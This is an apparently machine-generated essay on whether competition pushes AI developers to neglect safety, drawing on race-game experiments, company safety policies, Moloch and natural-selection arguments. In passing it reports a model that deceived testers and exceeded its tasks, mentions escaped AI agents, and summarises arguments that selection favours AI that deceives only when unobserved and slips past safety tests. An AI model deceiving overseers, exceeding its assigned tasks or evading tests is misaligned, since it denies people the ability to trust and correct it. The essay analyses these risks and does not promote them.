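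From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

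In a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected earnings in points:

| What the player and the rival do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
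| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

When the maximum is 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, players who had to be always safe or always unsafe would be in an assurance game, where each does best by copying the other.

But players choose again in every round, and the last row shows how much a player can earn from a single unsafe step. That step is enough to beat a rival who is always careful, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent barely reduces the temptation to take it.

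### What people did

Excluding the first round, people chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time. The share was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent at both higher levels. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who chose unsafe development that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so the extra unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part.

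The best predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. In one of the study's regressions, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe next by about 2.4, which would raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

Some of this apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking. In a regression that accounted for these differences, the effect of the rival's last choice was much smaller and just missed statistical significance.

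The experiment only modestly supports the idea that players who fall behind take more risks, though the idea is plausible in theory and the paper's title suggests stronger evidence. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, an effect that was barely significant. In the same regression, players who had just chosen unsafe were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

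### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game in August 2026, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the seven models compared with them ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5 nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent.

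The models also responded differently to danger. These are the shares of unsafe choices for the five models with published figures at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
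| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the level of risk, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is sensible against an opponent that reasons identically, because both copies make the same choice and so get the better of the two matching outcomes in the payoff table. People were playing against strangers, so they couldn't count on their opponents to choose as they did.

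Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. A model can therefore match the human average and still be a poor stand-in for a group of people. GPT-5.4 nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did, only weakly predicted what the model did.

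Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But among people, taste for risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play.

Some models may not have kept track of the race. In a test of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The researchers didn't report this test for the seven models above. They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models, and unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this is little evidence against the claim that more competitors mean more danger.

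### What a game for £2 can show

The human experiment is relevant to the competitive deployment premise, but it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Every player had a rival, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without one. Unsafe development also had a higher payoff in each round whatever the rival did, which gave people a reason to choose it apart from any fear of losing.

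Setbacks in the game also affected only winners, so a player who was far behind could choose the unsafe option at no risk. An AI catastrophe would hurt losing developers too, which should make a developer who is far behind more careful than a player in the game.

Unlike paid volunteers, companies can talk to their rivals, have boards, lawyers and engineers who can object, and compete for years over billions of dollars. Some of these differences favour caution and others favour haste.

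The game shows that people can take a lot of risk in a race without being unusually fond of it. It also shows that many pass up some advantages, since 42 percent of choices were safe even though the unsafe option always had the higher immediate payoff. Evidence about companies has to come from what they have done.

### The release of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but didn't release it at first. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic chose to use the model for safety research, and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

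OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had helped push OpenAI's leaders to launch quickly. If so, Anthropic's restraint didn't stop OpenAI from launching, and its unreleased model still sped up the launch.

Google had built a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but kept it from the public, partly because it made things up. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release, and that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing products. This is unusually direct evidence for the premise, because a company reconsidered its standard of caution in response to a competitor.

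Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented one in its search engine, Bing, the next day. Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife, and Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges.

OpenAI waited longer to release its next model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before the official release in March 2023. But Microsoft's chatbot had already been running on a version of GPT-4 since February.

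The companies moved fast because they thought being early mattered enormously, but it is less clear that they were right. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, yet was worth $965 billion by June 2026. Google also recovered from its late start. The episode is strong evidence that a rival's release can make companies less careful, but weaker evidence that caution would have ruined them.

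### Safety policies that allow for a careless rival

Some developers have since written the premise into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to check first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

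Google DeepMind also said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. In a 2024 revision, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In the February 2026 revision, it argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it limited its promise to delay dangerous development to times when it had a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

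The reasoning behind these clauses works better for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, a company adds little harm by weakening its own filter. Misaligned systems are different because each one is a separate source of danger. If one such system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second with the same independent chance raises the total to 19 percent, so a rival's carelessness gives a company no reason to think its own matters less.

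The clauses also differ in how easily a company could invoke them. OpenAI could invoke its clause only if a rival released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could invoke its own whenever it was not far ahead, as is normally the case among the leading American companies. On that reading, the policy would hardly ever oblige Anthropic to delay.

A policy of staying careful until a rival stops resembles what the players in the experiment seemed to do. It can keep everyone safe as long as nobody defects, whereas a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would defect even if its rivals were careful. But each company has to judge for itself whether a rival has defected, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that one has.

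### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The day before, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The argument against one laboratory pausing alone, as summarized by Fudan University, is that it would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

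In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

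Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considered the models of 2026 worth studying at length. But he committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to admit outside evaluators. Under his plan, limiting the pace of progress required companies to coordinate.

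Other chief executives agreed within hours. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier" and takes its title from Elon Musk's endorsement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in nine hours. However, a company gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown for everyone.

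OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing for October. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two related models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Testers found that GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its rivals, including Anthropic, kept releasing models that autumn, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

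On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a company might be especially keen to please investors.

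Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists other measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and some launches slipped.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers.
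- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future ones.

Rivals have had too little time to respond. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models, so at least one competitor was promoting the self-improvement that Amodei wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, though that falls short of a matching delay.

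### Two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project ran the delay through its model of AI progress and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company delayed one training run without stopping its research. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the January run can use what they learn.

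The 14-day waiting period could matter more, because restricting how a company uses its best AI system slows progress more than a late start on the next one. If Anthropic kept to the waiting period the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the same model estimates that full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

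A delay can make the world safer in ways that an estimate of lost time doesn't measure. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Aligning the next model better would also help, and that might require work before training begins. The estimate is still a good reason to doubt that the delay gave everyone else much more time.

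If the AI Futures Project is right about the delay's effect on progress, the delay seems to have barely weakened Anthropic's position. In Gan's race model, three equal developers each have a 33.3 percent chance of winning the prize. A developer that finished six weeks late would have about a 31.1 percent chance, and one that finished three days late would have 33.2 percent.

### Did competition allow it?

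These decisions are some evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. No law required either company to hold back, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on speed. Anthropic also did alone, on a small scale, what Amodei had said in September would require coordination. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed to the transfer of researchers as a sacrifice that a company wouldn't make for show. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

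The opposite reading is that companies hold back when doing so does their business little harm. OpenAI's customers already had a model less than a month old, and a replacement arrived within weeks. Customers would also have noticed GPT-6.1's faults. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same decision.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic was between training runs and would have spent the six weeks refining finished models anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, although the evaluators now working inside the company might be able to. The reader who defended the delay also suggested that Anthropic could now wait without losing much ground, because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems and Chinese companies were falling behind as American models became harder to copy. If so, competition still determined how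 long Anthropic could wait, but it was weaker than usual.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of improving the industry's behaviour by leading it. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds everyone up, and he also says that a company can set an example from second place, so Mowshowitz doubts that staying in front is worth it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice.

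Both readings fit a company that has some freedom within limits set by its rivals. Every pause in 2026 was shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. The closest example of an expensive pause is still Anthropic's 2022 decision not to release Claude, which lasted most of a year and ended after a rival had taken the market. One developer's restraint may make the world somewhat safer, as it does in Gan's model, but the premise is about the developer that doesn't hold back.

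Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January. That decision would be a better test of how companies behave in a race than anything they did in 2026, especially if a competitor had released a stronger model by then and customers couldn't see the remaining problem.

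## Competition as natural selection and as "Moloch"

The pauses of 2026 happened because particular companies decided to hold back. Some writers see competition as close to a law of nature, and think such decisions make little difference in the long run. They argue that if careful developers grow more slowly than careless ones, the careless ones will end up with most of the customers, chips and researchers, whatever any one company decides.

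The best-known statement of the idea is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch was an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps people doing things that none of them wants.

### How competitors give things up

In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and make art in their spare time. They multiply until the island can't feed any more of them. Some rats then give up art to spend longer looking for food, which makes them slightly less likely to die than the rest. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that took it up again would die out. The rats are as hungry as before, because they all now search equally hard.

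Alexander finds the same process in many other places. A clothing manufacturer who wants to pay workers more can't, because cheaper rivals would put the company out of business. Countries spend 5 to 30 percent of their budgets on armies, which they wouldn't need if no other country had one. In each case, competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do it prosper and the rest disappear, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. AI developers would be giving up time for safety work.

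Four of the fourteen examples describe a milder kind of competition, which prevents an improvement without wiping anyone out. Scientists might all prefer stricter statistical methods, for example, but one who adopts them alone will publish fewer striking results. The strongest version of the competitive deployment premise requires competition like the rats', in which whoever holds back disappears. Anthropic's history looks more like the milder kind, since the company prospered despite holding back its first chatbot.

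### What holds the process back

Alexander also asks why the world isn't much worse, and gives four reasons:

- Spare resources. When there is plenty for everyone, people can afford art and kindness without losing out to those who do without them.
- Physical limits. Even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let slaves eat and sleep, or they can't work.
- The need to please people. A coffee plantation can't let quality fall too far, or customers will leave, and it can't treat workers too badly while they can find other jobs.
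- Coordination. Governments, professional codes, traditions and friendships all punish people who take an advantage at everyone else's expense.

Alexander compares incentives to the terrain that determines a river's course. He adds that people can change incentives, just as they can level terrain and dig canals, but only when they have an incentive to do so. Anyone who invokes Moloch to show that nobody can stop an AI race leaves out this possibility of changing the incentives.

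He is much gloomier about the distant future, because he expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Robots don't need sleep, for instance, and a company that needs neither human workers nor human customers has no reason to please either. He hopes for a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values and is far enough ahead to suppress all competition. This would deal with competition after someone had built superintelligence, but not with the competition to build it, which the race models describe.

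Several replies dispute how strong the process is. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who despair are imagining nearly perfect competition, in which anyone unwilling to sacrifice everything else for an advantage soon loses. He argues that real competition is usually looser, so, for example, poisons don't keep ending up in coffee. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the outlook is much better if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent.

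Another reply, titled *Moloch*, asks whether a competitor can win by excelling at one thing or needs to be at least adequate at several. Competition will destroy the substance of a political campaign if appearance alone can win, but not if the campaign needs some substance as well to satisfy different voters. Competition between drug companies doesn't drive safety to zero, because a medicine has to be both effective and legal to sell. An AI developer currently needs capable models and some reliability, but customers can't insist on a minimum level of safety that they can't observe.

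### Hendrycks's argument from selection

In Alexander's essay the competitors are mostly people, companies and countries. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the idea to AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Natural selection occurs in any population, living or not, that has:

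- variation, so that its members differ;
- retention, so that later members resemble earlier ones;
- differential fitness, so that some kinds spread faster than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Businesses adapt them to different jobs, developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next, and buyers prefer some systems to others.

Hendrycks's other premise is that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. A lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of its own. Similarly, an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to perform better and more businesses will adopt it.

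Animals and people often cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people from AI systems. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has something to offer, and far more capable AI systems might need nothing from people. Natural selection can also favour helping relatives, but AI systems would resemble one another much more than they resembled humans.

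His definition of selfishness is broad enough that an AI system often counts as selfish if it takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Selection probably favours selfish systems in this sense, because much useful software qualifies. But the case for catastrophe depends on the further claim that selection favours systems that deceive their owners or seize power.

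### What the mathematics of selection leaves open

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. One common form is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $z$ is how much of the trait a variant has, and $w$ is its fitness, or how fast it spreads. A bar means an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when variants with more of the trait spread faster. The second is the effect of changes between one version and the next.

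Suppose half the AI agents in use are unscrupulous, meaning they will break the law if they expect to get away with it. The table shows how their share changes over a year in which the use of honest agents stays the same.

| What happens to unscrupulous agents | First term | Second term | Their new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their use grows by 50% | 0.10 | 0 | 60% |
| Their use grows by 50%, but developers repair a third of them | 0.10 | −0.20 | 40% |
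| Fines and lost customers cut their use by 20% | −0.06 | 0 | 44% |

The equation holds in all three rows because it is algebraically true of any population. It is therefore not enough on its own to predict whether honest or unscrupulous agents will spread.

### The three conditions in a market for AI

Variation works differently when people design the variants. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but AI developers choose what to build and test it before release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that tried to deceive researchers, so customers never had the chance to choose it.

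But training also produces traits that nobody designed, and developers can reject only those they notice. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished deception for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because deceivers behave well when someone might catch them. Safety tests could likewise remove only the AI systems that deceive clumsily.

AI systems easily meet the retention condition, but for now people largely control what is retained. A developer can retire a model or abandon a method, and a regulator can order a product off the market. People would lose much of this control if AI systems designed their own successors or copied themselves onto other computers. Hendrycks imagines many generations of AI passing within minutes, after which the original designers' intentions would hardly matter. AI already helps build its successors, so this possibility is less remote than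 it was in 2023. But Hendrycks relies on ordinary competition between companies and countries to explain why people would hand over so much control in the first place.

Differential fitness is the condition that matters most, because safety can help a product spread as well as hold it back. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer an enormous advantage, but people stopped using the browser as it became known as slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. Selection worked against the less secure product because its flaws harmed the people using it.

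Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules Deep Blue followed when it beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody fully understands how today's language models reach their answers. However, a developer with no rivals would probably also have given up this transparency, since systems that learn can do much more.

Selection also takes time. Suppose careless developers begin with 10 percent of the market. They will reach half the market in 23 years if their sales grow 10 percent a year relative to those of careful developers, and in a little over three years if their relative sales double every year. Anyone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years therefore has to show that carelessness brings a very large advantage or that careful developers will quickly copy careless ones.

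### A law of nature or a result of the rules?

Variants that spread faster always become more common, but whether careless developers spread faster depends on laws, customers and technologies. Carelessness may remain an advantage for a long time, but people can change the conditions that make it one.

The peppered moth is a textbook case of natural selection. Where soot from British factories blackened the trees, birds could see pale moths more easily, and dark moths became common. After clean air laws reduced the soot, selection continued but its result reversed, and pale moths became common again.

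Selection depends on the environment, which for AI companies includes courts, insurers, inspectors and customers. Hendrycks's unscrupulous agent has an advantage only if the gains from breaking the law exceed the fines. Hendrycks accepts the general point. He writes that coordination could "thwart natural selection", though he thinks it would have to be unprecedented, and he includes regulation among his remedies.

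A defender of the competitive deployment premise can reply that selection acts on the rules too. Alexander's examples include governments that cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses from one another, and politicians who must avoid offending their donors. These pressures are a good reason to expect weak rules, but selection among governments is slow. Countries seldom disappear, and it would be hard to name one that did so because its safety laws were too strict. Governments can copy strict laws from one another as well as lax ones.

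### A race in which players copy success

Researchers can use evolutionary game theory to calculate when selection favours safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and race. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something new, rather than working out their best choice. The human experiment described in the previous section used a version of the same game.

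A race lasts $W$ rounds at the safe speed. As in that experiment, safe players move at speed 1 and pay a cost, $c$, in each round, unsafe players move faster, at speed $s$, and the two share the round's revenue, $b$, in proportion to their speeds. With probability $d$, however, someone detects that a player is unsafe, and that player earns nothing in the round. One player's payoffs in a round are:

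| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | $\frac{b}{2} - c$ | $(1-d)\frac{b}{s+1} + db - c$ |
| **Player is unsafe** | $(1-d)\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $(1-d^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

Whoever finishes first also wins a prize, $B$, and players who tie share it. A player who is always unsafe then loses everything with probability $r$, the risk of disaster.

Han and colleagues mostly use $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$ and $B = 10{,}000$. In a race of 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the revenue. With a 50 percent chance of detection and a 60 percent risk of disaster, the average payoffs per round are:

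| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always safe** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Player always unsafe** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe development spreads through the population, although everyone would earn more if everyone were safe.

### When selection favours safety

In a short race the prize matters so much that one can ignore the revenue. Two safe players get half the prize each. Two unsafe players also share it, but they finish $s$ times as fast and keep it with probability $1 - r$. Since payoffs are averages per round, a population of safe players does better if $s(1-r)$ is less than 1, or

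$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

For safety to spread, safe players have to do better than unsafe ones when the two kinds are equally common. A safe player then gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, in both cases multiplied by $s(1-r)$. Safety therefore spreads if $\frac{1}{2}$ is greater than $\frac{3}{2}s(1-r)$, or

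$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

| Risk of disaster | Players earn more if all are | Strategy that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers their payoffs |
| 33 to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises their payoffs |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, since safety spreads anyway |

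Between about 67 and 78 percent, the game is an assurance game, but unsafe development still spreads because a safe player loses so much when it meets an unsafe one.

With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which takes the prize from all the safe ones. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent, so adding teams widens the range in which regulation would help.

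Detection hardly matters in a short race, since an unsafe player who loses a round's revenue can still win the prize. Han and colleagues find that even losing the revenue from every later round wouldn't change the result. Taking away the prize would change it. If the risk of disaster is 60 percent and a court strips an unsafe winner of the prize with some fixed probability, then by the same reasoning safety spreads when that probability is above about 44 percent with two teams, or 85 percent with five. The change in the law reverses which strategy spreads, even though the technology and the players' habit of copying success stay the same.

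### Long races and the danger of too much caution

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so players compete mainly for revenue. A third strategy then becomes important: conditional players start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. An unsafe player can exploit them only once, but in a short race that one unsafe step is enough to win the prize.

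Without detection, conditional players prevail over unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 25 percent. But when the risk is below 50 percent, players would earn more on average if all were unsafe, because being safe lowers their earnings in every round. Between 25 and 50 percent, selection therefore makes players more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking. Detection can make players even more overcautious. If it happens half the time, even players who are always safe prevail over unsafe ones at every level of risk, although below 33 percent everyone would earn more by being unsafe.

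These conclusions depend on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the players' payoffs and leave out the public. If a disaster in a short race also harmed outsiders by nine times the value of the prize, it would be better overall for all developers to be unsafe only when the risk of disaster was below about 3 percent, rather than 33 percent. The finding that regulation can do harm is therefore plausible for a product whose failures mainly hurt its maker, but it gives little support to a developer that risks a global catastrophe.

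Copying success also depends on some players surviving. Above 78 percent, safety spreads because players see others take risks and lose everything. Nobody could learn that way from a disaster that killed everyone, so in this respect the model understates the largest dangers.

### Punishment, rewards and unequal networks

Players can also change one another's incentives. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add safe players who slow down an unsafe rival but also slow themselves. A company might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. If the punishment stops both players completely and the prize is large enough, the punishers prevail wherever safety is better for everyone but would otherwise lose. The process that spreads racing can therefore also spread ways of restraining it.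 However, it is hard to see how a real company could stop a rival completely.

Punishment can also suppress useful innovation when the danger is low. Han and colleagues find that rewarding safe players, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids this problem in several cases.

Unsafe development also depends on which competitors are in contact with each other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races in which players compete only against their neighbours in a network. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. When a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes less common under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. But their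 simulated populations had at least 100 players, so the result may not apply to a handful of frontier developers.

### Would a planned economy race too?

Some critics blame capitalism for the AI race, but defenders of the selection argument can reply that the same pattern appears wherever there are rivals, including in planned economies. The Soviet Union had no private arms manufacturers, yet it took part in the largest arms race in history. Central control doesn't end rivalry inside a country either, because even a dictator has to satisfy generals and officials who might support someone else. Government agencies can also work against each other. Hendrycks describes how, in 2010, one American agency urged people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat.

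The reply is right that abolishing private profit wouldn't abolish rivalry, but how much this proves depends partly on what Moloch means. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Liv Boeree, who often speaks about Moloch, whether it would disappear in a one-party system. Boeree said that people would disagree, and that she preferred to define it around systems in which many agents compete. If Moloch means harmful competition, it is present by definition wherever competition is harmful, which doesn't show how common or strong such competition is.

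Even if rivalry is universal, its results vary, as the example of drug companies shows. Besides rivals, the competitive deployment premise requires that haste brings an advantage and that one developer's restraint doesn't stop the others. Both conditions can differ between a market and a ministry. A law that made early release unprofitable would restrain a company that might otherwise rush out a system to win customers, but it might not stop an official from hiding a fault to protect a career.

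## Whether AI safety writers have examined the premise

Critics who blame capitalism for the AI race often also say that AI safety writers take market competition for granted and look for technical fixes that would work within it. If the critics are right, much of the AI safety literature rests on the assumption its writers most needed to check.

### The charge

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, first published in Tech Policy Press, Schneier and Sanders (2026) distinguish faults in the technology from faults in the incentives around it. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Which happens depends on market incentives. Schneier and Sanders object that proposals to pause AI research, stop building data centres or have the government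 screen frontier models "fail to take into account the larger social problems that govern it".

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticizes safety researchers more directly in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Lovely writes that many of the first people to take the risk of extinction seriously either did "extremely theoretical research on how to control advanced AI" or started AI companies, and that a different type of person would have tried to stop others from building advanced AI. *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, also by Lovely, quotes the article's main passages.

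The best-known version of the argument comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), as quoted by the blogger Tim Boucher, suggested that technologists who dread a ruthless superintelligence are really imagining "a form of unchecked capitalism". Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance proves little. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that is no reason to think nobody will build one. Chiang's explanation of where the fear comes from also doesn't show whether it is justified.

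Schneier and Sanders's own examples don't fit the charge well. A pause would restrict competition directly, so it isn't a technical fix. They reject it partly because they think China's success with open models shows the futility "of any pledge to scale back deployment". That is claim (c), that one developer's restraint doesn't stop the others, and they discuss it in one sentence. Lovely also relies on strong commercial incentives, arguing that an AI model able to threaten humanity would probably be too valuable for anyone to unplug.

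Schneier and Sanders also do not consider how their reforms would affect a race. They want to tax and redistribute profits, enforce antitrust law, charge companies for their energy and environmental costs, and make directors answer to more than the majority shareholders. In Gan's model, three racing developers accept another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0825. If a tax took half the prize for commercial leadership and left ordinary profits alone, that threshold would fall to 0.0575, and the race would slow. A flat tax on all profits would have no effect, because it would reduce the prize and what developers stand to lose by the same proportion.

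Race models mostly give reasons to want fewer developers, so antitrust enforcement could make the race worse if it added more. But *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society, and someone who fears that most has a reason to want more competitors.

### A paper about when competition erodes safety

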